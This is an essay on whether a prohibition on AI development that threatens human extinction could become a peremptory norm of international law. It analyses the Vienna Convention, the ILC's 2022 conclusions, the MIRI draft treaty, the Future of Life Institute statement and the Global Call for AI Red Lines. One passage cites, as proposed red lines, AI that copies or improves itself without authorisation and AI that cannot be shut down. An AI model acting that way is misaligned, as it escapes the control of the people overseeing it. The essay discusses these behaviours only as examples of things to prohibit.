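# Could a prohibition on catastrophically dangerous AI development become jus cogens?

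## What makes a rule of international law peremptory?

Jus cogens (Latin for "compelling law") is a small class of rules in international law, also called peremptory norms, that bind every state, including states that object to them, and that no treaty can override. The bans on genocide, slavery and torture are examples. Most international law is not peremptory. A state can lawfully decline a trade agreement, for instance, or leave a fisheries commission.

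A ban on developing AI that could kill or permanently disempower humanity would be a new peremptory rule if it ever gained that status. Whether international law already contains a peremptory ban of this kind, whether it could come to contain one, and whether that would be good are separate questions.

Peremptory status would, at least in principle, bind states that could otherwise avoid a ban in two ways. If 150 states signed a treaty against building such AI, it would bind only those 150, and a state that wanted to go ahead could stay out without breaking any promise. If the ban later became customary law, the same state could object early and repeatedly, then claim that the customary rule did not bind it either.

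### Treaties, custom and the ways out of them

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. In the 1960s West Germany was in dispute with Denmark and the Netherlands over how to divide the bed of the North Sea. The Danes and the Dutch relied on a 1958 convention that favoured a boundary equidistant from the two coasts. West Germany had signed the convention but had never ratified it, which is how a state finally commits itself. In 1969 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, held that the convention did not bind West Germany.

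As a fallback, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that equal distance had become customary international law, which binds states without any signature. Custom arises from a general practice that states accept as law, so the practice alone is not enough. Governments nearly always receive a visiting president with a guard of honour, but they do it out of courtesy and do not think the law requires it. They also refrain from arresting one another's ambassadors, which they regard as a legal duty. The belief that the law requires or permits a practice is called *opinio juris*. The ICJ looked at how states had drawn their seabed boundaries, did not find this belief, and rejected the fallback argument too.

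In the North Sea judgment, the ICJ set out three ways a treaty can be connected to custom. The treaty may write down an existing custom. It may help settle a custom that is still forming. Or states may start to follow the treaty's rule so widely, and with such conviction, that it becomes custom and binds states that never joined the treaty. Rules that apply this widely make up general international law. *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022), by the UN's International Law Commission (ILC), is the main modern statement of the subject. It describes general rules as those with "equal force for all members of the international community", a phrase the ILC took from the North Sea judgment. The right of EU citizens to settle in one another's countries is not a general rule, even though it binds the EU's members.

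A state can also escape a customary rule, but only by objecting clearly and consistently while the rule is forming. Lawyers call such a state a persistent objector. A state that stays silent during that period is bound by the rule, even if it objects later. In the textbook case, Britain argued against Norway before the ICJ in 1951 that customary law forbade a state to close off as its own any bay more than ten miles wide at the mouth. The ICJ found no such general rule, and added that the rule could not have bound Norway in any event, since Norway had always opposed applying it to the Norwegian coast.

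States cannot derogate from a peremptory norm. States derogate from a rule when they agree to set it aside between themselves while leaving it in force for other states. They can usually do this with customary rules. For example, custom reserves the fish in coastal waters to the coastal state, but two neighbours may agree to let each other's boats in. Derogation differs from breach. A government that secretly tortures prisoners breaches the ban on torture, but the ban still applies to it. A state that fights in self-defence is not derogating from the ban on force either, because the ban itself allows self-defence. Because the ban on torture is peremptory, an agreement between two governments to torture each other's suspects on request would be void.

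If France breaks an extradition treaty with Brazil, normally only Brazil may complain. But states owe some obligations to the international community as a whole, or *erga omnes* ("towards all"), and any state may hold a violator of these responsible, even if it has not been harmed itself. The best-known recent example is the case The Gambia brought against Myanmar before the ICJ in 2019 over the treatment of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. No Gambian was among the victims, but the ICJ allowed the case because all parties to the Genocide Convention share an interest in preventing genocide. (Strictly, Myanmar owed the duty in that case to the other parties to the convention rather than to all states.) Every peremptory norm creates obligations *erga omnes*, but states can also owe a duty to everyone under a rule that allows derogation.

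### Articles 53 and 64 of the Vienna Convention

The written definition of jus cogens comes from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs how states make, interpret and end treaties. The convention deals with peremptory norms in two places.

Article 53 makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it. If a new peremptory norm emerges later, any existing treaty that conflicts with it becomes void and terminates under Article 64. In 1713, for example, Spain granted Britain the right to ship enslaved Africans to Spanish America. If an agreement like that had still been running when the ban on slavery became peremptory, the rule in Article 64 would have ended it, and the rule in Article 53 would make any new one void. Article 64 also shows that the states that drafted the convention expected more norms to become peremptory.

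Article 53 also defines a peremptory norm as a norm of general international law that the "international community of States as a whole" accepts and recognizes as one that allows no derogation, and that only a later norm of the same character can modify. States can therefore change a peremptory norm, but only if the new norm meets the same demanding standard of acceptance and recognition.

The requirement of acceptance and recognition was added late, and much of the argument about new peremptory norms depends on it. The International Law Commission prepared the convention, and its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) defined a peremptory norm only as one that permitted no derogation and that only a norm of the same character could modify. The draft did not settle who decides which norms qualify. When states met in Vienna in 1968 and 1969 to negotiate the final text, Finland, Greece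 and Spain proposed that the norm be one "recognized by the international community". The conference's drafting committee then inserted "accepted". Its chair explained that the pairing followed the Statute of the ICJ, which refers to acceptance in connection with custom and to recognition in connection with treaties and general principles of law. The final wording left the decision to states collectively, so judges, scholars and campaigners who argue that a norm is peremptory have to show that states regard it as such.

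Critics have long called the definition circular because it describes what a peremptory norm does without indicating which norms qualify. Italy told the General Assembly's legal committee in 2001 that the definition was tautological, and that lawyers and courts had tried to give it content by reading it as a set of bans on conduct that threatened basic human values and the survival of states and peoples. That reading would appeal to anyone worried about human extinction. The ILC quoted the Italian remark in 2022 as evidence that states connect jus cogens with fundamental values, but it did not make the gravity of a threat a test for peremptory status.

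The conference adopted the article in May 1969 by 87 votes to 8, with 12 abstentions. France voted against it, and then cast the only vote against the whole convention, which passed by 79 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions. France objected to jus cogens itself. In a paper written before Luxembourg ratified the convention, Luxembourg's Chamber of Deputies recorded that France had neither signed nor meant to accede, because it found the notion imprecise and thought it might threaten the stability of legal relations. The worry is reasonable, because if the list of peremptory norms is open and vaguely defined, no government can be sure that a treaty it signs today will still be valid in twenty years. Belgium stayed out for a long time for the same reason, and then joined.

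Article 53 of the Vienna Convention defines a peremptory norm "for the purposes of the present Convention", but despite French resistance, national courts, international tribunals and states also used the definition for other purposes, such as deciding what follows when a state breaks a peremptory norm. By 2022 the ILC could treat it as the general definition of jus cogens.

### The 2022 conclusions

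The General Assembly created the ILC in 1947 to help with what the UN Charter calls the codification and progressive development of international law. Codification means writing down the law as it stands, and progressive development means proposing how it should change. The ILC's members are lawyers who vote as independent experts, not on behalf of their governments, and the ILC has no power to legislate.

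The International Law Commission (ILC) worked on jus cogens for eight years. Its own summary of the project, *Peremptory norms of general international law (Jus cogens)*, begins in 2014, when the topic entered the ILC's long-term programme. In 2015 the ILC appointed one of its members, Dire Tladi, as Special Rapporteur, the person who researches a topic and proposes the text. Tladi wrote five reports. The second, in 2017, covered the criteria for identifying peremptory norms and started from the Vienna Convention. His 2018 report covered legal effects, and his 2019 report covered the idea of regional jus cogens and an illustrative list of peremptory norms. The ILC adopted a first version in 2019, sent it to governments for comment, and adopted the final 23 conclusions and their annex in May 2022. Commentaries explaining each conclusion followed in July.

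Conclusion 4 contains the test. To show that a norm is peremptory, one has to establish that

- it is a norm of general international law, and
- the international community of states as a whole accepts and recognizes it as a norm that allows no derogation and that only a later norm of the same character can modify.

Both criteria must be met, and the ILC describes the inquiry as two sequential steps. Evidence that states regard a norm as law is not by itself evidence that they regard it as peremptory.

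Two cases that the International Law Commission cites show how these steps work in practice. In 2012, in a dispute between Belgium and Senegal over the prosecution of Chad's former president, the ICJ found that the ban on torture was part of customary law and had become a peremptory norm. In 2001, a prisoner on death row in Ohio argued before a United States appeals court that abolition of the death penalty was jus cogens. The court rejected the argument because abolition was not even a customary rule, and so could not have become a peremptory one. A proposed norm that fails the first step is not peremptory, however strongly its supporters feel about it.

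Article 53 is awkwardly worded, and the ILC had to choose between readings of it. On one reading, the acceptance of states determines only whether the norm is general law, while the bar on derogation and the limit on modification are separate tests. The ILC rejected this reading for two reasons. A general rule is by its nature one that states have generally accepted, so the first test would be redundant. Immunity from derogation results from peremptory status, so it cannot be used to identify that status. Investigators can instead look for evidence of how states regard the norm, such as their public statements, legislation, court decisions and votes.

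In conclusion 2, the ILC describes peremptory norms as reflecting and protecting the fundamental values of the international community, as universally applicable, and as superior to other rules. Because these norms apply universally, a state cannot exempt itself by persistently objecting. Some members of the ILC wanted to delete the conclusion because they feared readers would mistake it for a further set of criteria. Park (2022) reported in *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)*, his statement as chair of the drafting committee, that most preferred to keep it. The committee moved it ahead of the definition to make clear that it added nothing to the test. According to the commentary, pointing to a norm's importance does not establish that the norm is peremptory. Values can support a case already established by evidence of acceptance.

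The annex lists eight norms that the ILC had called peremptory in its earlier work:

- the prohibition of aggression
- the prohibition of genocide
- the prohibition of crimes against humanity
- the basic rules of international humanitarian law, the law that protects people in armed conflict
- the prohibition of racial discrimination and apartheid
- the prohibition of slavery
- the prohibition of torture
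- the right of self-determination

The International Law Commission's (ILC) list of peremptory norms includes no rule about a technology or a weapon. This omission has limited significance because the ILC describes the list as non-exhaustive and expressly leaves room for other existing or future norms.

### What authority the conclusions have

The conclusions are not a treaty and are not binding in themselves. The ILC asked the General Assembly to take note of them, attach them to a resolution, circulate them as widely as possible, and commend them to states and to anyone who has to identify a peremptory norm. In December 2022 the Assembly could not agree on a response and deferred the matter for a year.

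A year later, states settled on much less than the ILC had requested. The UN General Assembly's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2023), adopted on 7 December, welcomed the end of the ILC's work and took note of the conclusions and of the range of comments that governments had made on them. It did not include the conclusions as an annex or commend them to anyone. "Takes note" is about the most neutral wording that UN drafters have, and a government that goes along with it acknowledges that a text exists without endorsing any of it.

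The wording was thin because it had to win consensus. The Assembly's Sixth Committee, where governments discuss legal questions, approved the text without a vote on 17 November 2023, and delegations then explained their positions. The United Nations' *Upholding Tradition of Consensus, Sixth Committee Concludes Seventy-Eighth Session*, a press summary of the meeting, reports that Mexico's delegate called the resolution the most "watered-down" in the committee's practice, accused a minority of abusing consensus, and dissociated his country from it. Lebanon's delegate, speaking for a group of delegations, expressed disappointment and objected to treating a vocal minority's view as the general will. The UN General Assembly's Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2023) names the group's 17 members, which include Brazil, Italy, South Africa and Belgium. Belgium had once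 stayed out of the Vienna Convention because of the article that the conclusions elaborate.

None of the critics denied that jus cogens exists, but they objected to the ILC's conclusions on different grounds. China's delegate opposed any lowering of the criteria and thought that the text did not faithfully reflect all parties' concerns. India accepted that peremptory norms rank above others but had asked the ILC to delete the list, because some entries were ill-defined and lacked the full agreement of states. Saudi Arabia wanted to require acceptance by all states, not just the very large and representative majority that the ILC required. Morocco thought that the ILC had worked too fast for the subject to mature. In the United Kingdom Mission to the United Nations' *Explanation of Position* (2023), the British delegate called the topic "so divisive" and told the committee that the conclusions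 did not in all respects reflect current law or practice.

The resolution set no date for returning to the subject. The omission was deliberate, since at the same meeting the committee arranged for the Assembly to return to the ILC's articles on the expulsion of aliens at its eighty-first session.

Courts and foreign ministries may still use the conclusions, though the ILC itself claims only a modest status for them. Under conclusion 9, the work of expert bodies set up by states is a "subsidiary means" of determining whether a norm is peremptory. It helps to show what the law is, but a judge who finds better evidence elsewhere can depart from it. Some parts of the conclusions also have stronger support than others. Conclusion 4 follows Article 53 closely, and Park reported that nobody had commented on it or proposed a change by the time of the final reading. Article 53 has no equivalent of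 the phrase about a very large and representative majority, and the list in the annex drew open objections. An argument that a ban on dangerous AI meets or fails the two criteria can therefore rely on the convention's text, while an argument that depends on exactly how many states must agree relies on a reading that some governments reject.

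## What exactly would the prohibition forbid?

Whether states would accept a ban depends on what it forbids, and people who want one have asked for quite different things. Three versions cover most of the range:

- The full ban: no state may develop superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, or let anyone under its jurisdiction develop it.
- The conditional ban: no state may do either of these things unless scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public consents.
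- The risk rule: no state may knowingly conduct or permit AI development that carries a serious risk of human extinction or comparable irreversible harm.

The full ban and the conditional ban would apply to a particular technology, while the risk rule would cover any AI that posed a specified danger, superintelligent or not.

### The proposals behind the three versions

The full ban comes from a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the treaty as an example of what governments could sign. Under Article I, the parties would promise not to "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence by any means, and to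 prevent anyone else from developing it within their borders and jurisdictions.

Article I contains no exit condition, but the draft as a whole is less absolute. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last for decades if necessary, and they suggest conditions that might justify ending it. Researchers would need a record, built over years, of solving problems in alignment, which is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. There would also have to be an established consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. The full ban adopts Article I without these conditions for ending the halt.

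The conditional ban comes from the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised in October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", lasting at least until the technology has "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control. By 26 July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names some of the better-known signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the retired American admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, told the institute that the proposal was "not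 a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

The closest proposal to the risk rule is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which three research and policy organisations launched at the UN in September 2025. The Global Call asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", which it defines as prohibitions on specific AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The campaign does not endorse any particular red line, but its examples include bans on AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation, and on AI that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it.

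Developing either kind of system might well break the risk rule. But the rule covers a narrower range of harms than the campaign does, since most of the campaign's other examples, such as mass surveillance and chatbots that pass themselves off as human, do great harm without threatening extinction. The rule's wording is also much looser. The organisers want governments to settle the lines in advance and make them clear enough to verify, whereas under the risk rule someone has to judge the danger afresh each time.

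### How the MIRI draft draws the line

Article II of the draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No laboratory can safely test whether a system meets that definition, and the treaty would already have failed by the time one did.

The draft therefore counts arithmetic instead. Training an AI model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well, and this takes an enormous quantity of additions and multiplications. Engineers call these floating-point operations, or FLOP. The draft sorts training runs by how many they use:

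| Operations in a training run | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Nothing |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | A report beforehand, approved methods only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | No such run |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | No such run |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would perform 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years, so a hobbyist is unlikely to break the 10²⁴ limit by accident. Large developers passed it some time ago. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴.

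Scher and colleagues would prefer to base the limit on what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. To connect the numerical limits with the definition, they add a rule that the parties are to presume that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation was aiming for superintelligence. A developer could not avoid this presumption by showing that its model was harmless.

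The draft also forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, for two reasons. Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so a ban on only the finished system might come too late. A developer might also pass that point without meaning to. By contrast, the treaty protocol on blinding laser weapons forbids states to use or transfer them but does not ban testing.

The second reason is that AI methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over two years a run of 10²³ operations could match what 10²⁴ achieves today, and a fixed limit would gradually become ineffective. The draft therefore restricts research that would make training much cheaper, spread it across small hidden sites, or produce better AI chips. Work on specific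 applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal.

A new technical body would decide which research falls on which side and could move the thresholds. Its director-general could change them immediately for thirty days if delay posed a security risk. After that, the change would need approval from an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto.

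### Three test cases

Suppose a state laboratory trains a system with 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Under the MIRI draft, the state is in breach whether or not it considers the system safe. It could have known this beforehand, because a laboratory has to estimate the computation to plan the run. But the draft's limit on computation would bind only parties to the treaty. For other states, the rule would be only that they must not "develop superintelligence". Such a state could reply that its system was not superintelligence, and it might well be right, since DeepSeek-V3 took about as much computation and has not given anyone the means to destroy humanity.

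Under the conditional ban, the laboratory's own assurance would not be enough, because one laboratory's view is not a scientific consensus. The state could still deny that the system was superintelligent, which would be easier because definitions vary. The Future of Life Institute describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but Hardin says "most" in the institute's own announcement. A system that beat every human at mathematics, programming and law but could not manage a long project might count as superintelligent under "most" but not under "essentially all".

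The risk rule depends on what the state knew. Officials who sincerely believe that a system is safe are not *knowingly* running a serious risk, however poor their reasons. Drafters could add "or should have known", but someone would then have to decide what a careful government would have concluded. The rule also sets no threshold for how likely extinction must be before the risk is serious. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance unacceptable, and few governments would openly disagree. A laboratory that put the chance at one in a thousand might claim to comply, although with eight billion people alive, that is an expected toll of eight million deaths.

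The more pressing case is a government that leaves a private developer alone, because companies lead the field. Under the MIRI draft, each government must stop anyone in its jurisdiction from exceeding the limits, and must have an agency that keeps track of researchers and penalises those who do forbidden work. A government without such an agency would be in breach before any company had trained anything. The draft also covers a company in one country that hires an engineer in another to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would have to stop the part that took place on its own territory.

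The Statement on Superintelligence does not specify whom the prohibition would bind, so the conditional ban has to add the duty on governments. The risk rule includes the word "permit", but a government that has never examined its AI companies can say it did not know of the danger. It would then be in a better legal position than a government that had looked and found something worrying, which would give governments a reason not to look. In practice the excuse would be weak, because company leaders have discussed the danger in public. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10 to 25%.

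A duty to control companies may also be harder to make peremptory than a duty to refrain. *Political Constructivism and Reasoning About Peremptory Norms of International Law* (Costelloe, 2011) describes peremptory norms as negative obligations, which tell states not to behave in certain ways. On this view, a ban on a state's own superintelligence programme has the usual form of a peremptory norm, but a duty to regulate private developers does not. The description may be too narrow, since the International Law Commission also lists the right of self-determination as a peremptory norm. Supporters of the AI ban still need the duty to regulate, because a rule that bound only state laboratories would leave out the companies most likely to build superintelligence.

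In the third case, a state obtains and runs a dangerous system developed abroad. All three versions as worded here refer to development, so none clearly applies. Article I of the MIRI draft also forbids deployment, but only of superintelligence. The draft lets people keep using existing models, and inspectors would check that AI chips were running old models and not training new ones. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that just running existing models could bring superintelligence much closer. They accept that the controls would also have to cover use if someone had already trained a model whose use could cause a catastrophe.

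The risk rule might apply if the state used the foreign system for AI research, because running it would then be a form of development, but it would not apply if the state used the system to design pathogens. Several examples in the Global Call for AI Red Lines would apply more broadly here because they cover deployment as well as development. Adding "or operate" to each version would close most of the gap.

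### Who decides, and when a state can know

Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council decides by consensus whether a party has broken the treaty. Other states would have a clear rule, but the United States and China, the two countries most likely to break it, could apparently each block a finding against themselves.

The conditional ban leaves the decision to scientists and the public, and neither has a procedure for making it. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines suggest that the UN's new Independent Scientific Panel on AI could set out a scientific consensus on where red lines should lie. The panel could perhaps report on safety in the same way. Public consent is harder to establish. Hardin cites a poll in which 64% of respondents thought that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, but the poll covered only Americans, and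 the risk would fall on everyone. The missing procedures matter less for now, because a government that wanted to build superintelligence today would know that it had neither a scientific consensus nor public support. Whether it had met the conditions would become uncertain once opinion started to shift.

States themselves would have to judge whether the risk rule had been broken, unless a treaty or a court provided another judge. A government could rarely be sure in advance that it was in breach, because that depends on a risk estimate that experts dispute. Other governments could not wait for events to confirm their estimate, because the risk in question is extinction.

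### Can a ban that may end be peremptory?

The conditional ban would allow superintelligence in some circumstances. This is compatible with a peremptory norm, which allows no derogation, because the condition is part of the ban and every state can rely on it. The ban on force likewise allows self-defence.

Suppose Japan and South Korea agreed that their joint laboratory could build superintelligence before scientists agreed it was safe, while the ban stayed in force everywhere else. Their agreement would derogate from the ban, and would be void if the ban were peremptory. If scientists later agreed that it was safe, and the public consented, every state, including Japan and South Korea, could go ahead without derogating from the ban.

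Only a later norm of the same character can modify a peremptory norm, and this requirement is harder to satisfy. Whether the ban would change once safety and consent were achieved depends on how it is written. If the rule is "No state may develop superintelligence unless scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public consents", meeting those conditions changes the facts but not the rule. Similarly, an armed attack allows a state to defend itself without amending the ban on force. The basic rules of humanitarian law are on the International Law Commission's list even though they apply mainly during armed conflict, and a peace agreement does not repeal them. The ban would also apply again if scientists later stopped broadly agreeing that superintelligence was safe, which a cautious drafter would want.

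The wording of the Statement on Superintelligence is less suited to a peremptory norm. The statement calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" the two conditions exist. Read literally, this means that someone would still have to lift the ban once the conditions were met. If the ban were a peremptory norm, only the international community of states as a whole could lift it, by establishing a new peremptory norm. The conditional ban would then be almost as hard to end as the full ban. Russell's description of the proposal as a safety requirement is closer to the "unless" version, and anyone who wants a peremptory rule would do better to use the "unless" wording.

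If a full ban on superintelligence became jus cogens, states would need a new peremptory norm before anyone could build it, even if researchers had shown how to do so safely. The MIRI draft treaty is much easier to change or leave. Its Executive Council can amend it by consensus, and a party may withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Neither clause could release a state from a peremptory norm. The compute thresholds also have to stay in the treaty, because one official can change them for thirty days and a peremptory norm cannot be changed that way.

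The draft's exceptions are harder to classify as conditions or derogations. The technical body could authorise training runs above the limit for purposes such as safety testing, medical technology and self-driving vehicles. If every state could apply on the same terms, these permissions would be conditions within the rule. But the United States and China could each veto any permission. If they approved their own projects and refused everyone else's, the permissions would begin to look like derogations, whatever the treaty called them.

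The conditional ban has a similar weakness if each government may certify for itself that scientists agree and the public consents. The ban would pass the formal test, because the condition would be available to every state, but it would restrain no one. A government could cite its own experts and voters while exposing the rest of the world to the risk. To restrain a state, the condition has to refer to opinion beyond that state, and someone else has to assess whether it is met.

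### Easy to endorse or easy to apply

The risk rule would be the easiest of the three for governments to endorse. No government claims a right to risk human extinction, and each can sign while maintaining that its own programme carries no serious risk. The rule is also hard to apply, because each government can deny that it covers its own programme.

At the other end, the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations is easy to apply but strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the limit allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times as much. The two leading AI powers, China and the United States, would therefore have to accept a limit that their developers have already exceeded. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist.

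The Global Call for AI Red Lines shows that it is much easier to find supporters before anyone has chosen the lines. Its signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind and Anthropic's chief information security officer. They could all sign because the campaign left that choice to later talks between scientists and diplomats. They signed as individuals, and their signatures are little evidence of what states accept as law. Some of them would presumably drop out once the text forbade a project their employer was working on, and governments would probably do the same.

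The conditional ban falls somewhere in between. It requires nothing of a government that has no plans for superintelligence, and it could eventually let a government that wants to build it proceed. But "superintelligence", "broad" and "strong" all need definitions, and each definition would lose the ban some support. India has already complained that some entries on the International Law Commission's list are ill-defined, even though those entries rest on decades of treaties and court decisions.

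Governments could try to avoid the trade-off by combining a treaty that supplies thresholds and inspectors with a short general rule that has peremptory force. The MIRI draft's presumption could connect the two, since the parties would treat any unauthorised run above the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence, and so as a breach of the general rule. But the presumption would bind only the parties. A state that stayed out would be subject only to the general rule, with no numerical threshold or inspectors, and such states are the main reason for wanting a peremptory rule.

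## Does international law already contain a rule against such AI development?

No treaty or customary rule bans states from developing superintelligence, either outright or until it is safe. International law requires governments to guard against serious harm from activities on their territory, and some lawyers argue that this already obliges them to regulate advanced AI. But a duty to regulate is weaker than a ban, and the International Law Commission's (ILC) first criterion for jus cogens requires the ban to already be a rule of general international law.

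### Custom, treaties and general principles

In conclusion 5, the International Law Commission names custom as the most common basis for peremptory norms and adds that treaty provisions and general principles of law may also serve. It found little practice to support the latter two, but did not want to rule them out in advance.

National courts usually treat jus cogens as the highest-ranking part of custom. A United States appeals court called it "an elite subset" of customary norms, and the Supreme Court of Canada called it a "higher form" of customary law. Treaties rarely serve as a basis for jus cogens because they rarely bind every state. When a treaty rule does come to bind everyone, lawyers usually say it has become custom. Roberto Ago, an Italian member of the ILC, said in 1966 that even if a peremptory rule began in a treaty, it owed its character to already being a rule of general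 international law. The ILC's best example of a treaty serving as a basis is the ban on force in the UN Charter, which almost every state has joined. Governments have not concluded a treaty prohibiting catastrophically dangerous AI development, and the MIRI draft is a proposal by researchers.

General principles of law are those that legal systems around the world share, such as good faith and the rule that nobody may judge their own case. They apply to all states, so they already count as general international law, but courts have seldom based peremptory norms on them. One of the few examples the ILC found is a 2003 advisory opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that equality before the law was jus cogens because the whole legal structure of national and international public order rested on it.

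A supporter of an AI ban could appeal to principles that legal systems share. Every legal system punishes killing, and many also punish people who recklessly endanger others, for example by racing a car through a crowd, even if nobody is hurt. But they let people build dams, run chemical plants and fly airliners over cities, provided they take precautions and obtain licences. The shared principle seems to be that dangerous activities need care in proportion to the danger. This gives some support to the risk rule in an extreme case, where no precaution would be enough. It gives little support to the full ban, because it does not single out superintelligence.

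### How a treaty rule becomes custom

A state's restraint can count towards a custom, but only if it comes from *opinio juris*, a sense of legal duty. In 1927 France objected to Turkey's prosecution of a French ship's officer after a collision on the high seas, arguing that states seldom prosecuted in such cases. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), replied that this would show a custom only if states had felt obliged to abstain. No state has built superintelligence because none has known how to, so this does not show a custom against building it.

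If governments concluded an AI treaty, its rule could come to bind states outside the treaty under conditions the ICJ set out in its 1969 North Sea judgment. According to the extract in *North Sea Continental Shelf cases*, the provision must have a "fundamentally norm-creating character", meaning that it could form the basis of a general rule. Very widespread and representative participation in the treaty might then be enough, even if little time had passed, provided that it included the states whose interests were specially affected.

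The equal-distance rule that Denmark and the Netherlands relied on did not meet these conditions. Under the convention, neighbours had to try to agree on a boundary first, and states could opt out of the rule by making a reservation. The ICJ also thought that too few states had joined the convention. It gave no weight to boundaries drawn by states that were parties or soon would be, because those states might just have been applying the convention.

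If 150 states joined an AI treaty and stopped their AI projects, the treaty alone would explain their conduct, so that conduct would do little to prove a customary rule. The proof would have to come largely from the states that stayed out, which would be the least likely to provide it.

The article of the MIRI draft that forbids superintelligence could probably pass the test of norm-creating character, because it sets one clear rule for every party. The limits on computation would have difficulty passing, because a technical body can change them and a state outside the treaty could not tell which version had become custom.

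It is also unclear which states are specially affected. Landlocked countries had little at stake in the division of the seabed, and by the same reasoning the states that matter most for AI are those able to build it, chiefly the United States and China. But the General Assembly used "specially affected" for countries that suffer harm, such as small island states, when it requested the climate opinion that the International Court of Justice (2025) gave in July. Kenya could therefore argue that a ban on superintelligence affects its interests as much as America's, because its people also have an interest in not being killed. It would be right about the stakes, but a custom against building something can hardly rest on the restraint of countries that could not have built it.

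### What governments have done so far

By early October 2026 governments had adopted many texts on AI, some of them binding. The main ones compare as follows:

| Measure | Legally binding? | Effect on frontier AI development | Does it show that states think the law forbids development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Yes, within the EU | Regulates it, and bans certain AI practices | No |
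| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Only on states that ratify it | Mostly regulates use | No, it leaves bans to each party |
| General Assembly resolutions (2024 and 2025) | No | Call for safeguards, and create a scientific panel and a dialogue | No, though one asks states not to use certain systems |
| Security Council briefing (September 2026) | No | None | No |
| White House accord (September 2026) | No | Companies promise controls and audits | No, it suggests the opposite |
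| US–China AI dialogue (September 2026) | No | None so far | No |
| State funding of AI | Only as a contract or budget | Supports it | No, it suggests the opposite |

The EU AI Act has the most legal force. It bans AI systems that pose an "unacceptable risk" to people, such as those used for social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) points out that the Act does not directly confront the risk of human extinction. The Act allows the largest models but presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, which the developer must assess and reduce. The MIRI draft would forbid training altogether at a tenth of that amount. The Act also exempts military systems and does not apply to research and development before a system reaches the market. European lawmakers evidently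 did not think that international law already prohibited training the largest models, since they wrote rules for selling them.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. Article 16 requires each party to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This is about as close as a binding text comes to addressing dangerous AI development. But the article covers uses of AI rather than its development, and each government decides for itself whether a ban is necessary. If governments had believed that general international law already imposed such a ban, they would have had no reason to leave the matter open.

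In March 2024 the UN General Assembly, where all member states are represented, adopted without a vote a resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It called on governments to refrain from using systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. Such resolutions are not binding, but they can be evidence of what states regard as law. The International Court of Justice has treated the Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states as such evidence. But that declaration set out duties that states already accepted as legal principles, whereas the 2024 resolution mostly encourages good policy. The resolution also covers only civilian AI, and although it asks states to stop using certain systems, it does not ask them to refrain from building any.

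In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but cannot tell governments to prohibit anything. Its findings could still affect the law later if they made it harder for governments to deny that a risk was serious.

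The Security Council can bind every UN member. In 2004 it ordered states to keep non-state groups from getting weapons of mass destruction, but it has done nothing similar for AI. On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Council, as the Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all* (2026). Because neither man spoke for a state, their statements do not help form customary international law, which comes from what states do and say.

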